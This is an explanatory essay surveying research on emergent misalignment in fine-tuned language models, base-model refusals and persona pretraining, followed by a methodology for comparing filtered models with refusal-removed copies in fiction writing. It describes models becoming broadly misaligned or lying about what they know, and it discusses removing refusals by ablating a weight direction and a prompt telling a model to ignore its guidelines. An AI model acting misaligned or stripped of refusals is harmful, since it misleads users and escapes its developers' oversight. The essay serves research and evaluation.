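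Marks and colleagues explain this by what the training examples imply about the character of the person writing the code. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code gives more weight to malicious and careless personas. A teacher who writes the same code for a class is only being helpful.

Two studies support the idea that training on harmful answers draws on something the model already had. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and looked for features that became more active. Strengthening one of these features in a Gemma model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after the training. Strengthening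 random features had almost no effect. The Gemma feature normally responds to text that tries to switch an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. The model had presumably learned from such text how people expect an uncensored AI to sound, so a writer who tells a model that it is now uncensored may be asking it to play that character.

Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical replies after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Blocking those differences throughout harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions in the activations changed nothing. Adding the differences to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But the blocking also stopped the model from learning the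 narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have prevented the training from working at all. Since Nadaf started from an assistant model, the experiment can't show whether the distinction between reckless and careful speakers came from pretraining.

Training on stories about villains seems to contribute less to emergent misalignment than training on replies written in a villain's manner. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

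Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the harmful training data in the original model's activations, and found that after training, the models gave the most harmful answers to the closest questions. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Form also mattered, since rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the substance cut the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average.

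They then compared the trained models with models instructed to be evil through a system prompt. If training had installed a general evil persona, both groups should have misbehaved on similar questions. On average, the prompted models showed almost no relation between distance and harmfulness, but individual models differed widely. With the evil prompt, the relation in Olmo was about as strong (−0.66) as after training (−0.65), while in Gemma it was strongly reversed.

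The distance and persona accounts are compatible if a persona's weight depends on the prompt. For example, the villain could have a weight of 0.4 for a question that resembles the training data and 0.02 for one that doesn't. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before the narrow training predicted how well aligned the answers would be after it, which is expected under both accounts. Li and colleagues' results do count against a single evil character that takes over everywhere. So do the results of Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, who trained versions of one model on six kinds of harmful data. Among the versions that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. Costa and Vicente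 (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the training also breaks down the model's representation of personas. The example above leaves this out because only the weights change and the personas stay fixed.

The newest explanation, from November 2026, doesn't require harmful examples. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model had favoured the right answer before training, the worse it behaved afterwards on unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60 per cent after training on the most absurd mathematics. The trained models wrote the wrong answers but still assigned the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice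 tests.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency is the cause. To test this, they taught the model false versions of 12 recent events using two sets of examples. One set came from instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the false version was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events and left the model's activations more in line with the false version. The two sets also differed in wording, so belief may not fully explain the difference. Either way, the result fits the persona view, because someone who keeps asserting what he knows to be false is a liar, and dishonesty was among the traits that rose most in the model's activations.

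Whichever explanation is right, the training creates a tendency rather than uncovering one. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 replies to the standard questions. It already had what it needed to portray a villain, but it began answering ordinary questions like one only after the training. If a retrained uncensored model is nasty about subjects it wasn't retrained on, the retraining examples are a more likely cause than an existing nastiness that refusals had held back.

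### Refusals by base models

The other finding, that base models also refuse some harmful requests, seems to point the opposite way. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent and the chat versions 90 per cent. Both kinds refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing post-training therefore removes the refusals it added, but not necessarily all refusals.

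The base and chat versions of two of the models, a small Qwen and Gemma 2 9B, appeared to refuse by the same mechanism. Blocking the chat version's refusal direction in the base model nearly eliminated the base model's refusals, so post-training had apparently strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

Contamination may explain the refusals of the first two models, which were trained after ChatGPT's release, when its apologies were already common on the web. Readers of the post added that Gemma's developers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and that the next generation of Qwen had been pretrained partly on instructions and answers. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter, and many were statements that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help.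 Blocking the refusal direction didn't stop them. In a later check, Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused 13 per cent of requests.

The prompt probably accounts for much of this. Kissane and colleagues formatted the requests as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and in human writing an assistant who receives a harmful request often declines. Pythia refused every harmful request when the prompt included a longer introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. One reader suggested that a base model would refuse less often if the prompt described a "henchman" instead. The researchers also identified refusals by their opening phrases, so they counted "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" the same as a moral objection.

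Base models' refusals are real tendencies, then, but they depend on the kind of document the model is continuing. The same model might refuse a request when writing as an assistant, yet write a murderer's confession when given the first page of a crime novel. Neither response is more the model's own than the other. Post-training makes the refusing assistant more likely and probably also adds something new. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons of base and assistant models in which a small share of features, under 1 per cent in one study, appeared only after post-training, and some of these related to refusal.

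### Setting a character during pretraining

If post-training can only select from what pretraining taught, a developer might do better to write the desired character into the pretraining text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). They wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and had a language model add first-person comments to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. Each comment followed a marker that introduces the assistant, and reflected on the preceding text in light of the constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5 per cent of the training text.

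Several models with 3 billion weights were trained on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout one model's pretraining data, only near the end of another's, and not at all in a third's. All the models then had identical post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the same character's manner.

The timing of the comments mattered. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the model with comments from the start of pretraining chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late version and 18 points less often than the untreated one. In smaller models, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late and untreated models put learning and creativity first. But comments near the end of pretraining worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks,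 which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

Post-training has to connect the assistant to the persona from pretraining, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they replaced the post-training answers with ordinary ones, the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article about a fifth as often as usual, and the untreated model never did, so some of what the assistant wrote must have come directly from pretraining.

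They also removed the refusals by blocking the refusal direction. Every model became much easier to misuse, but the early ones kept their lead on the dilemmas and on following the constitution. At least in these models, refusals are partly separate from the rest of the character, and a copy with its refusals removed still has some values.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, because they used only SFT, not preference training or RL. The models were also small, and the tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of evaluating free writing. Nobody asked these models to write fiction, so it isn't known whether an early commitment to truthfulness would make a model worse at portraying a liar in a story.

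Later training can still change a character formed early on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any one of three harmful datasets.

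## How to compare filtered and unfiltered models fairly

People who argue that filters spoil fiction often compare a hosted chatbot with an uncensored model on their own computer. If the murderer in the chatbot's story repents on the last page and the one in the local model's story gets away with it, refusal training could explain the contrast, but the two systems probably differ in many other ways.

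| Difference | Hosted chatbot | Uncensored local model |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Usually a recent release | Often an older release from another developer |
| Size | Often undisclosed and probably large | Small enough for a home computer |
| Numerical precision | The company's choice | Usually reduced to save memory |
| Chat template | The company's own | Whatever came with the download |
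| Hidden instructions | A long system prompt, and sometimes search results | None, or a default that the template inserts |
| Sampling settings | Mostly the company's choice | The user's choice or the program's defaults |
| External filters | Often present | Usually absent |

The choice of model and version can matter a good deal, apart from any filter. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which a user puts a model under social pressure, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. Across 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for models released since mid-2025. Models from different developers also behaved differently in ways that release date didn't explain. Google's, for instance, cited their own nature or rules at three times the average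 rate. Someone who compares an old Llama with a new Claude could easily mistake the effect of age or developer for the effect of a filter.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

A fairer comparison changes only one part. No pair is perfect, so the last column gives the main remaining problem with each.

| Pair | What it isolates | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights with and without a system prompt | The prompt | A default prompt hidden in the template |
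| The same weights with a chat template and with plain text | The template | Replies that aren't stories |
| The same model on two services, only one of which filters | The external filter | Different settings or precision on the two services |
| An assistant model and its refusal-removed copy | The edit that removes refusals | Side effects of the edit |
| Versions saved before and after one training stage | That stage | A change of prompt format between stages |
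| A base model and the assistant built on it | All of post-training | Different prompts, and assistant text in the base model's training data |
| A model and its compressed copy | Numerical precision | The method of compression |

Few developers publish matched checkpoints like Olmo 3's, so for most models a user can only test changes to the system prompt, template and precision, and compare the original with a copy modified to remove refusals.

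### A worked example

Testing the prompt and the weights together requires four conditions. The numbers in this example are invented and represent the share of stories with a bleak ending.

| | With the system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 10% | 14% |
| Refusal-removed weights | 18% | 30% |

The usual comparison uses only the 10 per cent and the 30 per cent, and credits the whole gap of 20 points to the missing safety training. Let $r_{00}$ be the rate for the original weights with the prompt, $r_{01}$ the rate after removing only the prompt, $r_{10}$ the rate after removing only the refusals, and $r_{11}$ the rate after removing both. The gap then splits into three parts:

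$$\underbrace{r_{11}-r_{00}}_{20} = \underbrace{(r_{01}-r_{00})}_{4} + \underbrace{(r_{10}-r_{00})}_{8} + \underbrace{(r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00})}_{8}$$

Removing the prompt alone adds 4 points, and editing the weights alone adds 8. If the two effects added up, the last cell would be 22 per cent. The other 8 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both changes are made together. This could happen if, say, the prompt asks for a hopeful tone and the refusal-removed model still follows it. The prompt would then suppress endings that the original model seldom produces even without it.

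Editing the weights raises bleak endings by 8 points with the prompt in place and by 16 points without it, from 14 to 30 per cent. It is therefore misleading to say that the weights account for 8 points without naming the condition, because the interaction belongs to neither change alone. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the effects multiplied instead of adding, the expected rate with both changes would be 10 × 1.4 × 1.8, or about 25 per cent, leaving an interaction of only about 5 points.

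Explaining the gap takes far more stories than detecting it. With 100 independent stories in each cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 9 to 31 points, so the gap is clearly real. The interval for the interaction runs from about −7 to 23 points, so there may be no interaction. With 1,000 stories in each cell, that interval narrows to about 3 to 13 points.

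### A stand-in for a model that never learned to refuse

The example treats the refusal-removed copy as the original model minus its refusals. An ideal control would be a model with the same training except for the refusal training, but no such model is available for most assistants.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue that the best available unfiltered model for comparison is a copy of the filtered model with its refusals removed. A base model has no refusals, but it also lacks the ability to follow instructions. Companies keep their helpful-only models private and usually build them for adversarial testing, not as controls. A retrained uncensored model reflects the quality of its new training text. Removing refusals by editing the weights adds no training text, so Yoon and colleagues expect it to leave the model's knowledge and abilities intact.

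They used copies of models with refusal removed to measure how much safety training reduces helpfulness when people ask harmless questions in different languages. The questions resembled dangerous ones, and an AI judge chose the more helpful of two answers, one from the original model and one from its copy. If the judge chose the copy's answer more than 50 per cent of the time, that suggests safety training made the original less helpful.

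They then checked the method against a real control. They trained two assistants from a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion weights, using the same 60,000 instructions for both, plus 20,000 safety examples for one and 20,000 ordinary examples for the other. The table compares this pair with a released Qwen3 model of 32 billion weights and a copy of it with refusals removed.

| Share of comparisons won by the model without safety training or refusals | Two assistants trained for the test | Released model and refusal-removed copy |
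|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

Both methods rank English highest, and their English figures nearly match. For Chinese, they differ on which model is more helpful. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers put unusual effort into safety training in Chinese, which their own small experiment didn't reproduce. That is plausible, but the pairs also differ in size and in everything else about their training, so we can't learn much about the edit itself from either result.

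Their question was also easier to answer with this kind of control. They mainly wanted to know whether safety training does more harm in some languages than in English, and a side effect that is the same in every language cancels out of that comparison. It would still affect a comparison between the original model's stories and the copy's. Fafuła's edited models became more optimistic on a task that had never caused a refusal, and Halloran's made more errors on questions about popular misconceptions. If the optimism carried over to fiction, it would make bleak endings less common, and the 8 points in the example would understate the effect of losing the refusals.

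Side effects might explain part of Yoon and colleagues' main finding. On two of their three sets of questions, refusals accounted for little of the difference between languages. When both models answered, the judge most often preferred one answer for being more usable or more complete. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses detail, but the edit may simply make models wordier, since Fafuła's edited models wrote longer justifications even when there was nothing to refuse.

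A refusal-removed copy is still probably the best control for most released models, if the test includes stories with nothing to refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that editing the weights raises bleak endings by 8 points in murder stories and by 5 points in stories about a village fête. If the edit's side effects are equally strong in both, only 3 of the 8 points are related to refusals. It would also help to test a copy with an unrelated direction removed, which Fafuła's study lacked.

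### Base models that have already met an assistant

Many recent base models have already trained on assistant-style text, so they are a less clean control for post-training as a whole than they appear. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data for midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, often include examples formatted as instructions. Most frontier models now go through this stage, according to the paper's slides.

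The base model of *Olmo 3* is a well-documented case of a base model that has already had a little assistant training. About 6 per cent of its 100 billion midtraining tokens are instructions with answers, including text from Tülu 3's SFT data. Another 8 per cent or so are synthetic reasoning text, some of it from models such as QwQ and Gemini. The Allen Institute added both to prepare the model for post-training. The studies that compare Olmo 3's base model with its later versions therefore measure the effect of further assistant training.

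Assistant text also reaches base models by accident. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* reports significant signs of AI authorship on 9 per cent of sampled websites in June 2026. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats OpenAI's old davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because its researchers couldn't rule out that newer ones, such as Llama, were trained on other models' output. Some developers try to keep such text out. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 excludes synthetic data and filters other models' output out of web pages.

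A base model doesn't write like an assistant by default just because it has seen assistant text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted phrases in training data and tested versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to the model's pretraining data, and about 2,660 times per billion in its SFT data. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, only 1.8 per cent of the base model's continuations referred to the writer as an AI, compared with 31.1 per cent after SFT. When the base model wrote as an AI, it was usually continuing a story about a chatbot.

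So a little assistant text scattered through a base model's training data probably does little harm to a comparison. Šekrst's result is weaker evidence about newer training recipes, which deliberately add assistant text in concentrated amounts. This could make a base model's stories more like an assistant's, and comparing the two would then understate the effect of post-training.

### Prompts that suit both models

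A base model and an assistant also need different prompts. Lu and colleagues gave base models the openings of sentences to complete. *Story Imprinting* (2026) put examples of a character's replies before the test, because a base model has no default assistant character. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues found that a small Qwen base model handled its assistant version's chat template without trouble, while a Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the format.

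Giving both models identical plain text makes the prompts match, but it also removes the template that the assistant normally uses. When Šekrst did this with the finished OLMo 2 assistant, the share of continuations that referred to the writer as an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent. The base model's share was 1.8 per cent, so removing the template eliminated nearly nine tenths of the gap between the two models.

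Whether to count the part of the gap caused by prompt format depends on the question. Giving both models plain text shows how post-training changed the way the model continues a document. Giving each model the format that suits it shows what a reader would get from each. A careful study would report both comparisons. A story opening works reasonably well as a prompt in either format.

### Rounded weights

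Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Many people run 4-bit copies at home. In these copies, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file is about a quarter of the original size. A 4-bit copy loses little general ability, but it is not identical to the original model.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two tests of refusal. In one test, a Qwen model's copy produced harmful text more often than the original, by 6 points according to an AI judge and 19 according to human labels. In the other, a Llama model complied with 45.0 per cent of the requests and its copy with 34.8 per cent. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests, so it was more reluctant to answer in general. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

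Kaya used 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals, to measure how much replies change when nothing important has changed in the model. Most of the 8-bit copies' replies still differed in wording from the originals', and the judge's verdict changed for between 3 and 10 per cent of requests. The changes in verdict went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A single story that turns darker in a compressed copy is therefore almost no evidence about the effects of compression.

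The number of bits isn't enough to predict whether refusal rates will shift either. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the rates by up to several points, but these shifts averaged close to zero. A different format with a similar number of bits, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, didn't shift the refusal rate of either the Qwen or the Llama model. So anyone reporting a comparison should name the exact file as well as the model.

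Kaya measured refusals, and no published study appears to have measured how rounding a model's weights affects the fiction it writes. The safest course is to give both models the same precision and format, as Fafuła did after finding the compression and template errors.

### AI judges of fiction

Researchers often ask another language model to judge the results because reading thousands of stories is slow. This can work for practical questions, but it is less reliable for fiction. On practical questions, Yoon and colleagues' judge and three human annotators chose the same winner in 88 to 93 per cent of comparisons where neither called a tie.

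*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected 100 stories by people on an online forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human readers and an AI judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote each one.

| Average rating | Human readers: human stories | Human readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
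|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The human readers found the human and AI stories about equally creative, while the AI judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity. A judge that gives every AI story the same score can't help anyone choose between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. Its marks for the human stories varied, but its ratings of surprise had almost no relation to the readers' (a rank correlation of 0.01), and for creativity the correlation was only 0.23. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge model. Asking it to choose between pairs of stories would have avoided the ceiling on its scores, but its choices might still have differed from the readers'.

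Those preferences could include a bias towards models from the judge's own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI judges favoured models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Researchers in that work linked the bias to how predictable the text was to the judge. The effect may be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points more than the other judges did, a Llama judge by 2.6 points more, and a Qwen judge by 2.8 points less.

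Family bias should also largely cancel out in a comparison between an assistant and its refusal-removed copy. It is a bigger problem when one of the models is a base model. The judge is itself an assistant, and if it gives higher scores to predictable, polished prose, it will tend to score the other assistant above the base model because both assistants had the same kind of training.

### Human readers

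A claim that readers prefer an uncensored model's stories needs to specify which readers, because lay and expert readers can have different tastes. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that lay readers often prefer AI stories to human ones, while experts consistently favour human writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges split in the same way before the fine-tuning. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a similar comparison with more readers, measured how much readers agreed with one another about quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.41 among readers with degrees in creative writing and only 0.08 among other college-educated readers.

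Judges also need to rate the texts without knowing which model wrote them. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, sometimes with false labels. Both groups gave lower ratings to text labelled as AI-written, and the effect was stronger among the AI models. Nobody seems to have tested the label "uncensored", but it may well lead readers to expect daring prose and rate the text as more daring than they otherwise would.

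### Failures that look like variety

An unfiltered model can score higher for diversity because it fails more often. In another invented example, suppose two models write equally varied stories, with a mean distance of 0.3 between any two. One model always writes a story. The other goes off task in a share $q$ of its replies, and each of those is at a distance of 0.9 from everything else. The expected distance for the second model is

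$$D = 0.3\,(1-q)^2 + 0.9\,[1-(1-q)^2]$$

If a fifth of its replies are failures, $D$ rises to about 0.52, an increase of more than 70 per cent, even though the stories are no more varied.

Leaving out the failures shows how varied the successful stories are, but hides how many bad replies a user would have to discard. It is better to report both the failure rate and the diversity of the successful stories. Variety within a story also isn't a substitute for quality. Tutone and colleagues measured how much the sentences in each story differed in meaning, and found that human readers tended to rate the more varied stories slightly lower for creativity.

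### Transcripts chosen for effect

Striking transcripts are even less reliable as evidence when people have tried one model more often than the other. If two models each produce a chilling confession 5 per cent of the time, a user who tries the hosted chatbot once and the local model thirty times has a 5 per cent chance of seeing a confession from the chatbot and a 79 per cent chance of seeing at least one from the local model.

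The choice of question can be just as selective. When asked whether it was conscious, Šekrst's finished OLMo 2 assistant answered no in 23 of 25 replies. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. After SFT alone, the same instruction had produced only 3 yes answers in 25, so the later stages of training had made them much more common. Yet a screenshot of one might look like a truth that training had covered up.

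### Counting prompts instead of stories

Large samples can also give false confidence. Twenty stories from the same idea share a premise, and some premises lead to bleak endings whatever the model. If $n$ stories come from ideas with $m$ stories each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same idea, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

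independent stories. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand stories from 50 ideas are worth about 149 independent ones when estimating a model's rate of bleak endings. The same number from 200 ideas is worth about 455. Adding ideas therefore helps more than adding stories to each idea.

The simplest remedy is to compare the models on the same ideas and treat each idea as one observation. This means subtracting one model's rate of bleak endings from the other's for each idea, then averaging the differences. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences across $P$ ideas, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{P}$. With 100 ideas and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2 points. Kaya compared copies this way on the same requests. Fafuła treated weeks, rather than individual stock decisions, as the independent units because decisions made in the same week share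 the same market.

### A short protocol

1. Compare an assistant model with a refusal-removed copy of exactly the same version, at the same precision and in the same file format. Test both with and without the system prompt.
2. Save the full text that reaches each model, including anything the template adds, and check that it differs only where it should. Use the same sampling settings throughout.
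3. Write about 100 story ideas, with several kinds of opening among them. Include murderers, selfish but harmless characters, and stories with nothing to refuse.
4. Generate ten stories per idea in each of the four conditions, or 4,000 in all. Keep every reply, and count refusals and failures separately.
5. Give human readers pairs of stories from the same idea, in random order and without labels. Say who the readers are, and ask about originality and quality separately, since researchers disagree about what counts as creative.
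6. Decide on the main measure before reading the results. Calculate the differences within each idea, and base the confidence intervals on the number of ideas.
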